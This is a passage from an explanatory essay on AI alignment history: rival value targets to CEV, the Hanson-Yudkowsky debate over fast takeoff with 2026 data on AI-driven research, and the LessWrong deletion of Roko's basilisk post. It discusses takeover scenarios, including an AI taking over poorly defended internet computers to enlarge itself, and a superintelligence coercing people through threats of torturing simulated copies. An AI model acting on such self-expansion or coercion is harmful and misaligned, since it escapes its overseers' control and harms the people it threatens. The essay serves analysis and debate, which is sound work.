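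His method had many settings, including the kind of average. One family of averages has the form

Mₚ = ((1/n) × Σ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

where sᵢ is the similarity between the proposed gobs and that of person i. Suppose plan X has similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 to three people, and plan Y has 0.6 to each. With p = 1, the ordinary average, X wins by about 0.67 to 0.60. With p = −1, which penalises low scores, X falls to about 0.42 and Y wins. The choice of p therefore decides how badly the AI may treat the third person. Goertzel considered it an advantage that such choices were visible, and suspected that CEV would turn out to have just as many if anyone described it as precisely.

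His proposal avoids guessing who people might become, but he admitted that it keeps more of their present faults. In a society where most people approve of slavery, a gobs that approves of slavery will score well on similarity. It might score poorly on consistency or evidence, but the method does not guarantee this. Yudkowsky had introduced extrapolation largely to allow for moral growth beyond such views.

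Goertzel drew on Roko Mijic's account of what an AI's value target should do. Mijic, a LessWrong contributor, wanted the AI to correct false beliefs and control the whole future alone. Later that year he based a notorious argument on an AI that followed CEV. Goertzel thought nobody yet knew whether putting a single AI in charge was best, and he did not want factual corrections always to override people's attitudes.

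In 2012, Goertzel renamed his idea coherent blended volition because readers had confused aggregation with averaging. LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition* traces the term to work on creativity by Fauconnier and Turner, who described how people combine two concepts into a new one. If one person wants a holiday in the mountains and another wants the sea, an average might be a plain halfway between the two, while a blend might be a mountainous coast. Some conflicts have no such solution, and somebody still has to judge which blend is best.

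### Bostrom's appeal to morality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered a proposal he called moral rightness, which is to tell the AI to do what is morally right and let it work out what that means. This avoids the choices about how far to extrapolate people and how easily a majority can overrule a minority. It would also stop the AI from doing something evil merely because extrapolated humanity wanted it.

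Bostrom's proposal resembles the position Yudkowsky held in 1998, which Bostrom criticised at the time. But Yudkowsky expected any sufficiently intelligent machine to be moved by moral truth, while Bostrom's proposal requires engineers to give the machine the goal of acting morally, which may be as hard as giving it any other complicated goal. The proposal also depends on there being a moral truth to find. Bostrom suggested that if there were none, the AI could fall back on CEV or shut itself down.

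The AI might also discover a morality that people would hate to live under. If the right action is to create as much pleasure as possible, the AI might convert all available matter, including people, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Bostrom therefore considered a weaker proposal, moral permissibility, under which the AI does what humanity's CEV prefers as long as the action is not morally wrong. People could then survive if sacrificing them is morally permissible but not required. If it is required, both proposals lead to the same result.

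### A target for a second AI

Yudkowsky later proposed CEV only for builders who are extremely confident that they can make an AI pursue a complicated target. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article from the explanatory website Arbital that LessWrong now hosts, he considered CEV too complicated for anyone's first advanced AI. He thought the first should probably carry out limited tasks, and that CEV might be an acceptable target for a second. According to the article, CEV also doesn't have to settle every disagreement. After extrapolation, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips, even if they still disagreed about pizza toppings.

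Giving the first AI a narrow task partly answers Hibbard's question about what would guide an AI before it understood humanity, since such a system needs no theory of everyone's wishes. But people would have to control that AI themselves, and they might disagree about what to do with it. By January 2026, Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence built with present methods would be nearly impossible to align at all, so for him choosing between CEV and its rivals is less urgent than stopping people from building one.

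Other writers on LessWrong have looked for a simpler target. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* proposes that an AI's only motivation should be to keep taking and following its principals' commands. People could then correct the AI as they learned more, without first defining human values. The outcome would depend on who gave the commands and what they wanted, the problem Hibbard raised in 2003 about the owners of powerful AIs.

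## Hanson and Yudkowsky on how fast AI would take off

The choice of which values to give an AI matters most if one AI gets so far ahead that its values prevail everywhere. In late 2008, ten years after their first exchange about takeoff speed on the Extropians list, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how likely this was. Their debate made "foom" the usual nickname for a takeoff that is very fast and local, meaning that one machine or project leaves all others behind.

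### Two authors and no judge

Hanson and Yudkowsky held the debate on the blog Overcoming Bias, where they were the main contributors. A notice from the month the blog opened, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), describes it as part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. AI was a minor subject there. A description quoted in Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias* lists psychology, economics, statistics and "even a bit of Artificial Intelligence now and then". Thousands of readers still followed the debate, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later post on Astral Codex Ten.

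*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects 55 posts, all but three of them by Hanson or Yudkowsky. They answered each other in long posts, and each chose which points to take up. Anyone could comment, but nobody set the agenda or judged who had won.

Hanson and Yudkowsky settled some small matters quickly in the comments. On 16 November, Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor in a field will outdo the rest, and invited readers to add more. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson was using "unfriendly" to mean "dominant". Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence. Yudkowsky then agreed with every factor on the list and suggested several others, many of which Hanson adopted.

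### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson had opened on 12 November by asking readers to imagine they were investors. A company called UberTool wants money to develop tools that help improve one another, and it will keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. Bursts of mutual improvement do happen, he wrote, but they usually run out quickly, and no more than three in human history had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

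Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools for building tools. Engelbart's team had a working system by 1968, when he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have been so far ahead with such a general technology, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements, usually from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AIs should do better.

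Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's project was too small to compare with AI. He wanted to compare AI with the arrival of animal or human brains, and thought even farming set too low a standard. In a later post he called Engelbart "insufficiently recursive", because a computer mouse helps an inventor work but doesn't change the inventor's brain.

On 18 November, Hanson set out what he and Yudkowsky agreed on. Both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that it carried almost unprecedented risk, and that somebody should be working on how to make it friendly. Hanson expected it to come first from emulation, or scanning a human brain and running a copy on a computer. Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI directly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly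 powerful. Hanson put this at less than 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%.

### Yudkowsky's case: a designer that redesigns itself

Yudkowsky began with the origin of life. For the first nine billion years after the Big Bang, a star that burned longer than others did not pass this advantage on, and each new star arose by accident. The first molecule that copied itself changed this. If it had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of forming and then made 10¹⁰ copies, copying would make it ten billion times more common, but Yudkowsky thought the copying errors mattered far more. Each faulty copy had a slightly different design, and the better designs spread and produced variations of their own.

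Yudkowsky called the search for rare and effective designs "optimisation". Evolution had optimised brains, and brains had then optimised tools and knowledge much faster. But evolution never redesigned its own way of working, and people have invented everything with roughly the same brains. In *Hard Takeoff*, posted on 2 December, he argued that an AI able to rewrite its own methods of thinking would remove this limit, because each improvement would also make it better at improving itself.

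Yudkowsky compared this to the difference between spending and reinvesting the interest on bonds. Someone who puts $100 into bonds at 10% and spends the interest receives $100 over ten years, while someone who reinvests it gains about $159. He expected self-improvement to depart much further from past experience than this, because the AI would change the rate of return as well as reinvest the proceeds.

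Yudkowsky also had an argument for a fast takeoff that did not depend on self-improvement. Chimpanzees share about 95% of human DNA, and he thought a few late changes might have produced most of the difference in ability, although he called this only a light suggestion. If an AI's designers reached a similar threshold, its ability could jump before it had rewritten any part of itself.

An AI could also acquire more hardware. Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that needs fifty years to carry out its planned improvements. It takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents them, and gets 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times faster, the fifty years become five, and every later improvement applies to the larger system. He likened this to adding uranium to a pile until a chain reaction sustains itself. The brains of human ancestors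 took about five million years to grow fivefold, whereas a successful AI might spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

Yudkowsky expected the real break from earlier progress to come when an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers. It would have to be able to rewrite both its own code and the standard textbook on AI.

### Hanson's case: sharing, growth and content

Hanson also expected dramatic growth. He read history as long periods of steady growth that ended in rare jumps to a faster rate. The jumps he identified came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. If the pattern held, another jump would be substantially overdue within a century. The change would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every week to month. Doubling every month would make it about 4,000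 times larger in a year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* describes Hanson's view as "a gradual affair", which fits his picture of many inventors building on one another's work, but not his growth rates. Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether one project could capture such a jump.

Hanson thought it had become harder for one competitor to leave the others behind. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, whereas farming and industry spread to many groups. He attributed this change mainly to information leaking between competitors. People copy what works, common standards make copying easier, and firms that buy one another's parts share the benefits when one of them succeeds.

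An invented example shows how this argument differs from Yudkowsky's. A firm adds 10 points to its lead every month, and its rivals then erase half of the lead by copying. The lead is 5 points after the first month, 7.5 after the second and 8.75 after the third, and it never reaches 10. If the firm also uses its lead to speed up its own research, it might gain 10 points plus one and a half times its existing lead each month. Its lead would then be 5 points after the first month, 11.25 after the second and about 19 after the third, and it would keep widening even though its rivals still erased half of it each month. Yudkowsky called this property "recursivity". Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term, and that he did not see why AIs would have a greater cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

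Hanson applied his argument to brain emulations, which he expected many competitors to build. Carl Shulman objected in a guest post that the first project to succeed could copy its best researchers and put them to work on better emulations. An emulation could therefore set off the same kind of local takeoff without anyone writing an AI from scratch.

Hanson also argued that a capable mind depends more on a huge store of knowledge about particular subjects, which he called content, than on clever general design, or architecture. He defended Cyc, a project whose staff had spent more than twenty years entering common-sense facts by hand. If Hanson was right, an AI with a brilliant new design would still have to acquire knowledge that others already had, and buying or copying it would tie the AI to the wider economy. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not fear Cyc even on a computer the size of the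 Moon, because he thought nothing in it could use the extra power.

Some readers of *Hard Takeoff* sided with Hanson on this. One, who called himself luzr, expected a working AI to have a small program and a vast set of learned numbers that nobody could easily interpret. Such an AI might understand its own program perfectly and still be unable to redesign its mind. He also thought it would have to test its ideas in the world, as physicists do with particle accelerators. His description was closer to today's neural networks than either of the two routes Hanson had listed as feasible, hand-coding and emulation.

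### What each round of improvement returns

Suppose an AI starts with a capability of 100 and its first round of self-improvement raises this by 10%. Its growth after that depends on how much each later round adds.

| Percentage growth in each later round | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half that of the round before | 110 | 121 | 121 |
| The same as the round before | 110 | 161 | 259 |
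| Twice that of the round before | 110 | 865 | about 515 million |

The AI in the top row never gets much past 121. The middle row shows steady exponential growth, and the bottom row shows an explosion. Software can easily behave like the top row because it may be near a ceiling. *Why AI May Not Foom*, a LessWrong discussion, gives the example of a program that is 25% efficient, which can double its efficiency only twice.

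Yudkowsky argued that a system improving itself would probably either stall or accelerate sharply, because steady growth requires returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. He called this narrow range the "soft takeoff keyhole". A reader objected that the growth rate in Yudkowsky's own bond equation can take any value, so nothing separates slow growth from fast, and asked why he did not try to estimate it. Another reader, Phil, said that someone who couldn't make numerical predictions had no grounds for ruling out a takeoff of six months. Yudkowsky replied that one can estimate how small a target is without knowing where a projectile will land. Phil answered that the AI would at first develop on a human timescale, because people would do all the early work on it and it would still depend on the human economy for parts afterward.

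Phil's point weakens the keyhole argument considerably. The table assumes that the AI gets no outside help. If growth is proportional to effort, the people running the project in the top row can keep growth at 10% by doubling the number of researchers and computers every round. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that most industries have grown in roughly this way, with companies spending more on research to keep up steady progress as ideas get harder to find. Steady growth therefore needs no lucky coincidence as long as somebody can pay for it, and the keyhole is narrow only for an AI that has to improve with fixed resources.

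A mathematical explosion, in which capability reaches infinity by a fixed date, is also harder to get than the bottom row suggests. Capability in that row is enormous after ten rounds, but it stays finite however many more follow. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that such an explosion can happen only if the rounds get shorter and their length shrinks towards zero fast enough. A round that includes making chips or training a large model may take months or years, and it probably has a minimum length. But growth like that in the bottom row would be fast enough for Yudkowsky's argument.

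### Which comparisons count

The two men had met at a conference in Oxford shortly before the debate, and Hanson had suggested testing Yudkowsky's theory against past growth rates. Yudkowsky wrote that this surprised him, because it had never occurred to him that the theory should produce numbers.

Forecasters take an outside view when they predict from the record of similar cases, and an inside view when they predict from how the case itself works. Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for things like building projects, where people are too optimistic and the record of earlier projects is a better guide than the plan. Engineers can use an inside view for a moon rocket because they understand each part precisely. He thought neither method worked for something wholly new, where people cannot agree on which past cases are similar. There he recommended a "weak inside view", which means reasoning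 about causes but drawing only rough conclusions, and only where the evidence is lopsided.

His example was Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power. Human engineers had produced that trend, and he said progress should speed up if minds running a million times faster replaced them. This is a good argument for faster progress, but it doesn't show that one project would have all the fast engineers, which was the point in dispute.

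Hanson preferred to apply standard methods to unusual subjects. He trusted ideas from the study of economic growth because many people had tested them on many different events. Hanson thought that Yudkowsky relied on his own concepts, which hardly anyone else had adopted, and that Yudkowsky therefore had to show that they worked. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not think of a historical case in which a weak inside view had predicted better than a trend. But Hanson's trend consisted of four jumps, whose dates are partly guesses, and he gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

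### Why they did not converge

Both men believed that rational people should not go on disagreeing. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions cannot knowingly hold different estimates of the same thing. A rational person's estimate is evidence, so each should move towards the other until they agree. Hanson drew a practical lesson from this in a talk described by Econlib, saying that people who disagree with you are usually more right than you think.

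Raising a claim's probability from 1% to 10% requires evidence eleven times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Hanson and Yudkowsky's dozens of posts did not supply it. An estimate is only as informative as the method behind it, and each man doubted the other's method. Yudkowsky thought Hanson's growth rates revealed little about a world with AI because they described a world without it. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's theory was elaborate and untested. Both had read the same history, and neither named an observation that would change his mind.

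Yudkowsky took up Aumann's result in *The Mechanics of Disagreement*, one of the last posts. The theorem assumes that both people are ideal reasoners and know it, so it offers little help to people who suspect each other's reasoning. Each could explain the disagreement by supposing that the other had made the mistake. One of Hanson's last posts was titled *What Core Argument?*, so after a month he still didn't think he had seen the case he had asked for.

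They debated again in June 2011, this time in person, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the leaders of an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had. According to Hanson, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson thought this was little evidence of who was right, because the person with the unusual position tends to gain votes in such debates. He narrowed the dispute to the size of the undiscovered insights into thinking in general. If a few huge ones remain, whoever finds them might get far ahead, but if there are thousands of small ones, no single team will find most of them.

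In spring 2012 Muehlhauser, the director of Yudkowsky's institute, asked Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong contributor, to summarise and analyse the debate. Sotala released a draft that November, according to LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, and the 2013 book includes the final version. It runs to more than fifty pages, which suggests how hard the argument was to extract from the posts. Sotala was not a neutral judge, since Yudkowsky's institute had commissioned the summary through its director.

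Yudkowsky went some way towards Hanson's method in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the technical report that closes the book. He defined the central problem as the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligent an AI becomes by using its extra intelligence to improve itself. He proposed that each side write down its curve for this return and say which historical observations would refute it. Hanson had wanted something of this kind since 1998. The report does not supply a model that settles the dispute. In 2014 Hanson answered Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with a post titled *I Still Don't Get Foom*.

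### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games. It reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself and was stronger than every earlier version. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) claimed this as evidence for his side. He argued that the program did better without the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries, that its design was simpler than its predecessor's, and that DeepMind had not needed to build it from many companies' parts.

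Yudkowsky also stressed how quickly Go programs had improved. In about two years, they had gone from losing to professionals to being far beyond them, without any program redesigning itself. He admitted that he had lost money betting against such quick progress.

The result counts against Hanson's emphasis on content, at least for Go. But the rules of Go are complete and a computer can play millions of games quickly, so the program could generate all the experience it needed. Few jobs meet these conditions. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and asked those who made it to state plainly what an AI could not learn quickly from the world. In his reply, Hanson disputed how much a board game can reveal about the complexity of a general AI. The result is also weak evidence about self-improvement, because DeepMind's engineers designed the program and it never designed a successor.

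Large language models have since partly supported both views. A fairly simple general design turned out to be very powerful, as Yudkowsky had argued, and nobody had to enter facts by hand. But companies train these models on a vast amount of human writing, the accumulated content that Hanson thought essential.

The argument resumed in 2021 between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected fast but continuous change. Christiano had already proposed a measurable test. A takeoff is slow if the world economy completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles in one year. Even the "slow" side was therefore predicting growth of about 19% a year, the rate at which an economy doubles in four years.

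### The evidence of 2026

Recursive self-improvement was an abstract idea for half a century, then became a business strategy for AI companies within a few years (Conitzer, 2026, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*). As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked an AI to train the largest language model it could, and it did so without further instructions. When he asked for improvements, it tried several, with some success. The model was far weaker than the AI that built it, so this showed that an AI can train and improve a model, but not that it can build a better successor.

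The laboratories report that AI is contributing more to their research. Anthropic's researchers estimated in early 2026 that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. The company also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of its human researchers. A model from April 2026 did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. These figures come from companies with products to sell, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. A survey of technical workers by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

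None of these numbers shows directly which row of the table AI research is in. Cunningham and colleagues tried to work it out. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, and asked whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if nobody added staff or computers. Their condition is

return to research × extra research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

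They set the return to research at 1 because research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms had both been tripling every year. The 6.5 comes from the past relationship between computing power and index scores, and it means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For efficiency to double again at the same pace, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, which requires an increase of roughly 15% per point.

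Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a model from February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4. Each doubling of efficiency would then multiply research effort by only about 1.5, and progress would slow without more people and chips. AI research is still in the top row of the table, and outside investment is keeping it going.

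The authors call this a rough calculation, and small changes can reverse the result. If productivity rose twofold rather than fourfold, the figure drops from 9% to about 4%. But they cite a newer estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient every year. Using tenfold instead of threefold in the formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which 9% exceeds. They also think the effect of each point has been growing, so an average over the whole period may understate it.

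Even a real acceleration might stop early. If a training run consists of two tasks that take 50 days each, and AI makes one of them a hundred times faster, the run still takes 50.5 days. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making programs run faster, and less with new designs. AI could therefore produce a spurt of progress that ends once the slower work takes up most of the time. The need for computers to run experiments and the scarcity of some kinds of data could also limit progress. In August 2025, a panel of experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. Expert forecasters gave 8%.

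So far AI has not risen suddenly and without warning from a single project. Several companies have improved their models in public for years, and they pay for chips with money from customers and investors, much as Hanson's picture of a connected economy would suggest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that self-improvement can happen through a research organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, rather than through one AI rewriting itself. Hanson was less accurate about the route and the timing. He expected emulations to come first and accepted older AI researchers' opinion that directly built AI was many decades away. Conitzer now finds it hard to name a task that researchers are confident AI won't manage soon.

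Yudkowsky's main prediction is still unresolved, because he expected the break only once an AI could do AI theory as well as people. If that starts a self-sustaining acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues think one company's small lead over another could become very large. The estimate that would give the best warning depends on the share of research budgets that laboratories spend on running AI models, which they have not published.

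## LessWrong's rules of discussion and the deletion of Roko's post

Yudkowsky opened LessWrong in early 2009, soon after he and Hanson had failed to agree about takeoff. According to LessWrong's history page, he meant to teach reasoning there until it had a lasting community that would keep producing AI safety researchers, and then return to research. On SL4 he had tried to improve the arguments by controlling who took part, but LessWrong let anyone register and relied instead on shared reading, shared habits and votes.

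### Reading, numbers and disputed words

LessWrong members' shared reading was the Sequences, essays that Yudkowsky wrote from 2006 to 2009 and grouped by theme to be read in order. They cover probability, errors of judgement, the use of words, quantum physics and ethics. Members could answer a familiar mistake with a link to the essay about it instead of explaining it again to every newcomer. This rewarded people who had done the reading and let them build on one another's work, but it discouraged outsiders, including specialists who knew a subject well but didn't know Yudkowsky's terms for it. Relying on these essays also gave his own opinions an advantage, because they mix standard results from psychology with contested claims, such as his view that an exact copy of a person's mind would be that same person.

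In one of the essays, "Taboo Your Words" (2008), Yudkowsky advises people who disagree about a word to stop using it and say what they mean instead. He applies this to the question of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. If one person has to say "vibrations in the air" and the other "something that somebody hears", they find that they agree about what happens in the forest. People who can describe what they expect to observe do better under this rule, and nobody can win by insisting on a definition. It helps less when the word carries a moral judgement, because people can agree on every fact about an act and still disagree about whether it was wrong.

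Members also expressed their beliefs as probabilities. Someone who gives ten claims a 90% chance each and sees only five come true was clearly overconfident, but someone who called all ten "likely" can argue about what they meant. The risk is that readers can't tell from a probability alone whether it was made up or based on measurement.

Multiplying numbers could also lead to conclusions that most people found repellent. In 2007 Yudkowsky asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an enormous number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. He answered that the specks were worse. If the torture is 10¹⁵ times as bad as one speck, the specks do more total harm when more than 10¹⁵ people get one. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that tiny discomforts add up to the equivalent of agony, which many readers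 did not accept.

By default, the software collapsed comments whose vote scores fell too low, and readers had to click to see them. This discouraged insults and weak arguments and gave writers a reason to be clear. But readers had only one kind of vote for both bad arguments and opinions they disagreed with, so a well-argued but unpopular comment could also be hidden.

Yudkowsky also asked members to avoid AI and the singularity for the site's first weeks, until May 2009, so that a community interested in reasoning could form before those subjects took over. The restriction favoured topics that newcomers could judge without special knowledge. It also briefly postponed criticism of the Singularity Institute's main ideas, which members were discussing at length by 2010.

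### Roko's argument

One member who did so was Roko Mijic, who posted as Roko. The entry *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a site hostile to LessWrong, describes him as a respected and prolific contributor who was an intern at the institute in the summer of 2010. On 22 July he posted about people who want to give everything they can to reducing existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) but feel guilty about neglecting those they love. The next day he posted a proposed solution, in which he raised the possibility that a well-meaning superintelligence would punish people who had given too little.

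The argument needs an unusual theory of how to make decisions. LessWrong's *Roko’s basilisk*, the site's own account of the affair, introduces this theory with a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same time, and neither can see the other's choice:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $10 each | $0 for you, $15 for the other |
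| You defect | $15 for you, $0 for the other | $1 each |

Under causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, a player should consider only what their choice will cause. Defecting brings a player $5 more if the other cooperates and $1 more if the other defects, so two players who reason this way both defect and get $1 each.

Now suppose that the other player is an exact copy of you. The copy will make the same choice as you, so the only possible results are $10 each and $1 each, and you do better to cooperate. Yudkowsky meant his timeless decision theory to capture this reasoning. A player who follows it chooses as though deciding the result of a calculation that the copy is also carrying out. Neither player has to influence the other, so the reasoning would still apply if one of them lived a century later.

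Roko applied it to people and a future AI. An AI that doesn't exist yet cannot threaten anybody, but people can imagine what it will do. If they imagine it accurately, their expectation will match its eventual decision, much as one copy's choice matches the other's. His argument runs as follows:

1. People succeed in building a superintelligence that follows CEV, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what humanity would want if it were wiser.
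2. About 150,000 people die every day, and many of them would have lived if the AI had arrived sooner. It therefore has a reason to want people in its past to have worked harder on building it safely.
3. Some of those people will give more if they expect the AI to punish them for holding back.
4. The AI might therefore commit itself to punishing everyone who knew about existential risks but gave less than all their disposable income. If they had died, it could punish simulated copies of them.
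5. Such a threat works only on people who think about it, so the AI would single them out. Those who had never heard of the problem would be safe.

The decision theory matters in the fourth step. By the time the AI exists, people have either given the money or kept it, so an AI that considered only what it could cause would have no reason to punish anyone. People who foresaw this could ignore the threat. An AI that used timeless decision theory might regard its decision to punish and people's earlier expectation of that decision as results of the same calculation. Roko granted that the punishment would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

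Roko meant the argument as a criticism of CEV, though many later accounts describe it as an appeal for donations. In the comments he proposed that the institute replace CEV with a value target that would not allow an AI to threaten people who were trying to reduce risks. When someone remarked that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, he answered that he was on the mob's side.

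Roko also offered worried donors a way out. Under an interpretation of quantum physics that Yudkowsky defended in the Sequences, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of the world. If a donor bought a lottery ticket and firmly resolved to give any winnings to the cause, some version of the donor would win and pay. Roko thought the AI might accept this as fulfilling the bargain.

### Why most readers rejected it

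Most readers who examined the argument objected that the AI would have no reason to carry out its threat, because punishing people uses up resources and can't change what they did. Timeless decision theory weakens this objection, because an agent that can bind itself to keep a promise against its later interests can bind itself to carry out a threat in the same way.

Yudkowsky raised another objection on Reddit in 2014. Two copies can cooperate because each knows exactly how the other decides, but nobody knows this about a superintelligence that does not exist. The AI would do best if people believed the threat and it then did not carry it out. To be influenced by a real threat rather than a bluff, a person would have to understand the AI well enough to tell the two apart. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth could do this, even someone who was trying to be blackmailed.

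People can also refuse to give in. Suppose that the AI gains G whenever its threat makes someone help, and spends C on each person it has to punish. If a share p of the people it threatens give in, the threat is worth making only if

p × G > (1 − p) × C

With G = 10 and C = 1, the AI gains from a threat only if more than one person in eleven gives in. It can only lose by threatening somebody who never gives in to threats, so it has no reason to do so. It might still gain by threatening a crowd if a fifth of them were frightened enough to give in, and it would then punish those who refused. According to RationalWiki's entry, however, an AI that can't predict someone's refusal doesn't have an accurate enough model of them for this kind of bargaining to work.

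Yudkowsky also thought it obvious that an AI following CEV would not torture people for failing to help. He wrote that if he expected a design to do this, he would build a different one. This fits badly with his 2004 admission that CEV might treat minorities terribly. People who knew about existential risks but gave too little would be a very small minority. Roko's picture of CEV was far-fetched, but it was a version of an objection Yudkowsky had once taken seriously.

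The argument also depends on many separate assumptions. RationalWiki's entry lists a dozen. If nine independent assumptions each have an even chance of being true, the chance that all nine are true is (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. Roko later spoke of probabilities of about 1 in 500. Anyone used to multiplying the probability of an outcome by its stakes could find even a probability that low frightening if the punishment lasted long enough.

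A better answer is that other imaginable AIs would reward or punish the opposite behaviour. If an AI that punishes people for not helping is no more likely than one that punishes them for helping, giving away all your money makes you no safer. Yudkowsky made this point in the original discussion. Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, has the same weakness, since some other god might punish those who believe for the sake of a reward. Roko himself made the comparison with Pascal in 2020.

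None of these objections is a proof. Yudkowsky had not published a complete version of his decision theory. According to LessWrong's account, nobody has shown formally whether agents following theories of this kind would give in to blackmail.

### Why Yudkowsky deleted the post

Members often posted strange extensions of the site's favourite ideas, and others usually voted them down and moved on. Yudkowsky reacted to Roko's post with fury. In a comment that Beth Singler's *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* dates to 24 July, he called Roko an idiot and told readers in capitals not to think in detail about blackmailing superintelligences, because only such thinking could give the superintelligences a motive to carry out the blackmail. He said he was banning the post because it might give people nightmares and might make real blackmail more likely, though he doubted that any reader knew enough for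 that.

Yudkowsky deleted the post and all its comments within hours. In a notice, he claimed that the post had done "actual psychological damage to at least some readers" and that this justified removing it even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case". He also banned any further discussion of the subject.

Yudkowsky later said that he had never believed Roko's version. He was shocked that somebody would think he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured and then immediately publish it. He had treated it as an information hazard, a true or plausible idea whose spread could do harm. He feared that somebody might repair the argument's faults, and he saw nothing to gain from letting people read it, so he thought its probability did not matter. He also admitted that it was foolish to shout at Roko, and called the deletion "a huge mistake".

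This explanation mostly agrees with what he wrote in 2010. His angry comment was about distant blackmailers in general and hardly discussed CEV, which supports his claim that he was thinking of possible variants. But the word "hopefully" suggests he was less certain at the time than he later remembered.

Yudkowsky was wrong that the post had no possible benefit. Roko had described a way in which the institute's preferred value target might harm people, and a design team should hear about such risks, even unlikely ones. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that an intern at the institute could have raised the matter privately. But the ban applied to everyone and removed the rebuttals along with the argument. Readers who were already frightened could no longer find most of the reasons for thinking they were safe.

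Roko left the site and deleted everything he had written there. He returned briefly in December and wrote that he wished he had never come across transhumanism or the singularity, because they had given him the means to harm himself through a moment's carelessness.

### A threat against the moderator

In the autumn of 2010 another user, waitingforgodel, responded to the ban by threatening to raise existential risk by 0.0001%, or one in a million, whenever Yudkowsky censored a post or comment. He planned to email people on the American right in support of a law that he thought would make an unsafe AI more likely to be built first. On 10 December, in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, he reported that he had carried out the threat twenty minutes after Yudkowsky removed something. He was also building a program to detect deletions and a website to republish the deleted material.

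The responses were typical of the site. Readers quickly downvoted waitingforgodel, as his title records. They also calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of killing 6.79 billion people, the risk he had named, was equivalent to killing 6,790. Somebody asked why nobody was counting people who might live in the future, which would make the figure far larger. The calculation showed how disproportionate the threat was, but it relied on waitingforgodel's guess at the risk, and nobody could check whether a few emails would have such an effect.

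Much of his post was about what to call his threat. He asked whether a fine for driving without a seat belt was "blackmail" or "terrorism", and argued that his threat was likewise a rule with a penalty. Both sides agreed on the facts, since everyone knew what he had promised to do and when. Even without those words, they would have disagreed about whether one anonymous user was entitled to endanger everybody to change how a website was run.

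One reader who had disliked the censorship and upvoted waitingforgodel's earlier comments told him that he was losing the high ground. Another argued that the only correct response was to ignore him, whether or not he was sincere, so that nobody would learn that such threats work. Yudkowsky did ignore the threat, as he had advised people to do with blackmail from the future. This gave waitingforgodel nothing to gain from carrying out the threat, but he said he carried it out anyway. Refusing to give in protects only against people who make threats to get something and stop when that fails.

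### Distress and rumour

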